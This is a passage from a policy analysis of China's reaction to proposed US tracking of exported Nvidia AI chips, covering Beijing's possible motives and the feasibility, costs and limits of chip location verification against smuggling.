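China could plausibly have a real security concern even if the H20 has no hidden controls. American lawmakers were openly proposing to put tracking into exported chips, and their bill at the time also left open the possibility of remote shutdown. A Chinese official could reasonably worry about what a future law or software update might add. The reported notices were also strictest for government and national-security work, where a hidden control would do the most damage.

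Later events fit this explanation less well. ByteDance and Tencent reportedly received thousands of H200s, which belong to the same generation as the H20. If the CAC really believed that Washington could switch off Nvidia's chips, it is odd that two of the country's largest internet companies could install more of them. Nvidia's private explanations may have satisfied the CAC, or the CAC may have been worried mainly about government systems, but it has not announced either.

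Support for Chinese chipmakers explains more of what happened. The state planning agency, which was reportedly involved, leads the country's drive for technological independence, and its involvement would be strange if the inquiry into backdoors were purely technical. According to Fudzilla, officials had also rethought their position after real-world tests of chips from Huawei and Cambricon, two Chinese companies that had supplied alternatives during the American ban. US officials' remarks gave a government trying to build up Huawei a further reason to discourage purchases. According to Geopolitechs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had publicly described the H20 as outdated and said that selling it could help curb Huawei's growth in China.

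This motive would also explain why China might discourage purchases of the H20 but admit some H200s, since domestic chips could more easily replace the weaker H20. The drawback was that Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips. TechRadar describes the large technology companies as hesitant to give them up for weaker alternatives. A government that cared only about AI progress would probably have let them buy Nvidia's chips.

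Chinese officials also found Lutnick's remarks "insulting", according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. In a television interview in mid-July 2025, he said the US was not selling China its best chips and wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Tom's Hardware points out that the word recalls the Opium Wars, in which Britain forced China to open itself to the drug trade.

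The news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, dates the CAC's guidance to about a week after the interview. If that is right, the timing fits, and the guidance came before the public summons, at about the same time as the security ministry's warning. But the Financial Times' source, a person close to the regulators, said that Lutnick's speech gave the regulators "one more reason" to push Chinese chips. This suggests that the campaign was already under way and the insult sped it up.

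The evidence that China was bargaining with Washington is mostly circumstantial. The summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm, as Chen noted in *For Nvidia* (2025). A summons is useful in negotiations because it worries a company with influence in Washington and is easy to drop. H200 deliveries also began within about two months of Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, which might reflect a bargain or just the time it takes to process licenses. But China attached no public demand to the summons, and refusing chips that Washington had just agreed to sell is an awkward way to ask for looser export controls, unless the aim was to show that China could manage without the chips.

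The evidence doesn't clearly show how much each motive mattered, partly because different agencies may have had different ones. The CAC could have been worried about backdoors while the planning agency wanted customers for Huawei, and both would have discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Support for domestic chipmakers seems the most likely reason the pressure went beyond government work and the H20. The American tracking proposals probably affected the timing and gave the CAC an argument it could make in public. If Congress abandoned tracking and Chinese regulators still told companies to avoid Nvidia, the security explanation would look much weaker.

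## Do these reactions make chip tracking infeasible?

China's reaction does not make chip tracking infeasible, because most of the chips that need checking are sold to buyers in other countries, such as Malaysia and Singapore, where Beijing has no say over the terms of sale. Nvidia's objections are less convincing now that it requires some foreign customers to run monitoring software. Tracking still has serious limits, mainly because smugglers can fool a location check or keep a chip from reporting.

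### How well would location checks work?

In its September 2026 study, CSET compared five ways to locate a chip: inspecting it in person, inspecting it by video, having it mailed in, keeping an inventory in software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and the timing of its replies to trusted servers. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the study, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only in-person inspections and reply timing currently qualify. The other methods are not secure enough.

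Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence gives the customer a list of machines to sort into zones. This is a kind of inventory software, which fails CSET's test.

CSET says reply timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time. Even with that accuracy, the method might not distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait.

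The researchers also compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and in-person inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than reply timing did. This result depends on the model's assumptions, including how often smugglers would fool the system, and running more scenarios doesn't make those assumptions more reliable.

CSET describes the overall cost as "feasible but non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think tank, estimated that a software scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run. Paying people to follow up on suspicious results would probably cost more than the servers and software.

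CSET proposes that companies first choose their own methods and that BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, decide after a testing period whether to require particular ones. It would also make a single organization responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before anyone uses it, and each could otherwise claim that the next company was responsible. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers. Nvidia would have such a conflict because it runs Fleet Intelligence itself and would be helping to catch its own customers.

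CSET concludes that location checks would improve enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise thinks the added expense could deter some smugglers but that nobody can know how many. CSET also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. A well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location, so a passed check is less reliable when the adversary is a government than when it is an ordinary smuggler.

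An opinion piece in Tech Policy Press by a government-relations strategist points out that a GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The author concludes that real-time tracking is "simply not feasible at scale". The example shows only that regulators also need other checks, including cloud providers verifying who their customers are. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify, with different methods for each.

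### The industry's objection and Foster's account

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

The most convincing part of this objection is that the technology is untested. CSET itself wants a testing period, and no public trial seems to have shown how well the method withstands attempts to defeat it. The claim that the technology is new is less convincing. Before the bill appeared in 2025, Bill Foster, who now co-leads it, said the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* also describes the methods as relatively mature, though it finds that no single one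 suits every case.

Infeasibility is a weak objection to the committee's version of the bill. The text that Rehman quotes requires a mechanism only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. Commerce would therefore not have to require a method that didn't work.

Foster says Nvidia has been more confident in private than its trade group is in public. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on November 12, 2026, he recalled that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that he said they "never put anything in writing" and that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026)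 adds that Foster did not ask them why the company wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

Foster has an interest in showing that his bill can work, but his account is plausible because Nvidia had already built software that could estimate which country a chip was in. Still, "we can do this" may mean only that Nvidia can build a location check, not that the check would catch a determined smuggler.

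Nvidia has also questioned whether enough chips are smuggled to matter. When MIT Technology Review asked in October whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, Nvidia replied that the known diversion was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. But *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. The range is wide because most evidence comes from smugglers who got caught, but even the low end would be a substantial share of that total.

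### Would tracking drive foreign customers away?

Reber warned in his post that built-in controls would damage trust in American technology, and Nvidia has since lost most of its Chinese business. No law required tracking at the time, however, so at most the prospect of tracking could have driven Chinese customers away. Washington caused one large loss by blocking the H20 in April 2025.

Nvidia probably did lose some orders over the prospect of tracking. Days after the summons, a senior US official said that possible "software or physical changes" to chips were being discussed, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). A Chinese company planning a data center could reasonably have decided to wait.

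China's later decisions fit industrial policy better than concern about backdoors. In January 2026, while the tracking bill was still before Congress, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy H200s. Reuters, as relayed by the Washington Examiner, described this as an attempt to balance the country's need for AI against the development of its own industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that Beijing can also approve imports selectively or tie them to purchases of Chinese chips. Requiring a company to buy Huawei chips would help Huawei but would not protect the company from a backdoor in its Nvidia chips.

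The American terms of sale were unattractive too. BIS required H200s bound for China to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. This raised the price, and a buyer who feared tampering would presumably have worried about the laboratory as well. Nobody can say how many sales Nvidia lost because of tracking, but they are probably a small share of its losses in China.

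Customers in other countries are a better guide to how much business Nvidia would lose over tracking, since it would mainly affect them. Nvidia probably wouldn't require Fleet Intelligence if it expected many of them to leave, although Congress was putting heavy pressure on the company when it decided. A customer that dislikes Nvidia's requirement can look at chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. If a law covered both companies, the customer would have to accept the checks or turn to Chinese or other foreign chips. Nvidia could therefore lose less business under a legal requirement than it does under its own policy.

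How much data the software collects will also matter. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, argues that a location check would reveal only a chip's approximate region, not the models or data on it, and that chip operators already monitor far more, including power use and temperature. But Fleet Intelligence also sends Nvidia that kind of operating data, so this argument doesn't fully apply to the product that neoclouds must now install. Nvidia could make the requirement easier to accept by offering a version that checks only identity and location.

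### Chips sold legally to China

Beijing can keep out chips that are sold openly. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported less than $3.3 billion in licensed sales of such chips to China over two quarters. If those sales included all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for under $5,500, while an H200 normally sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia had not recorded most of the chips as Chinese sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high. Even a much smaller stockpile would show that an American license alone does not get a chip into China.

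If Congress required location checks on these chips, Beijing could refuse to let them in, and the United States could do little about it. A refusal would cost Nvidia sales, but it would not weaken export controls, because chips that China refuses do not reach the Chinese military.

Tracking would achieve less for chips licensed for China anyway, because they are supposed to be there and Washington wants to know who uses them. The Institute for Security and Technology considers this very difficult to verify, because buyers can redirect chips after import or hide behind shell companies, and China deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military technology. A location check might show that a chip had moved from Shanghai to Chengdu, but not that an army laboratory had rented it in Shanghai.

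### Chips in third countries

Beijing cannot veto a sale to a Malaysian cloud company. The buyer needs Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia or the US government can make monitoring a condition of the sale. Tracking could also do the most good in sales like this. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, lists shipment through Southeast Asia among the active routes by which restricted chips reach China.

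China could still interfere, for example by pressing governments in the region to object, and those governments may have objections of their own. A server in Singapore can time a chip's replies without anyone visiting the data center, but American inspectors need permission to enter a building in Malaysia. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper on checking compliance with AI treaties, warns that on-site inspections can raise concerns about privacy and sovereignty. The simplest solution would be to include a right of inspection in the export license or sales contract, so that the buyer agrees to it before the chips arrive.

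### Diverted chips

Smugglers will not install monitoring software voluntarily, so even a mandatory system will receive few reports from chips that have already reached China. However, it can show that a chip has stopped reporting.

When a chip fails to report, investigators know its last confirmed location and which company was responsible for it at the time, but not where it is now or whether anyone has done anything wrong. Suppose a system covers 100,000 chips, 2 percent are offline at any moment for repairs or other ordinary reasons, and smugglers have taken 500. About 2,500 chips will fail to report, four out of five of them for ordinary reasons.

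When chips stop reporting, investigators can narrow down which ones were smuggled. A repaired chip starts reporting again, while a smuggled one usually doesn't, and 64 chips that disappear together from a new customer are more suspicious than 64 scattered failures. But waiting to see which chips return gives smugglers time to move them, since flying servers to another country takes only a few days.

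IAPS proposes checking reply timing first, then following up on anomalies with a video or on-site inspection. If the customer cannot produce the chips or account for them, Nvidia should stop selling to it and BIS should refuse it further licenses. Without such consequences, a company could ignore the missing reports. But Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, and a system that produces thousands of leads will not help much if the bureau can investigate only a few dozen.

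A halt to sales also works only on customers who want to buy again. A shell company set up for one large order can disappear once the chips are gone. Stopping it requires checking the buyer before the sale or tracking the shipment, since IAPS notes that reply timing gives little visibility while chips are in transit or storage. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments under investigation, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. These devices don't need the smuggler's cooperation, but they give Chinese buyers a concrete reason to suspect American hardware, even though the authorities reportedly used them only on selected shipments.

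### Verifying a US–China agreement

China's distrust would matter much more if the US and China agreed to limit AI development and wanted to verify each other's computing clusters. Such an agreement would need China's cooperation, while export controls can work without it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten methods of checking compliance. A country can use some of them on its own, but others require the country being checked to admit inspectors or accept agreed hardware.

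After the H20 dispute, China would probably reject a system in which Nvidia holds the keys and an American company runs the servers. The two governments could instead attach separate monitoring devices to the chips, built to a design both had examined, or rely more on inspectors. Each would still worry that the other had hidden something in the equipment. Nvidia's attestation also wouldn't work on Huawei's chips, which are a growing share of the chips an agreement would have to cover.

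Smuggled chips would be a further obstacle. China could not fully account for its clusters without revealing these chips, which supplied about a third of its computing power at the end of 2025 if Epoch AI's median estimate is right. An agreement would probably have to let China declare them without penalty, which Congress might find hard to accept after spending two years trying to stop the smuggling.
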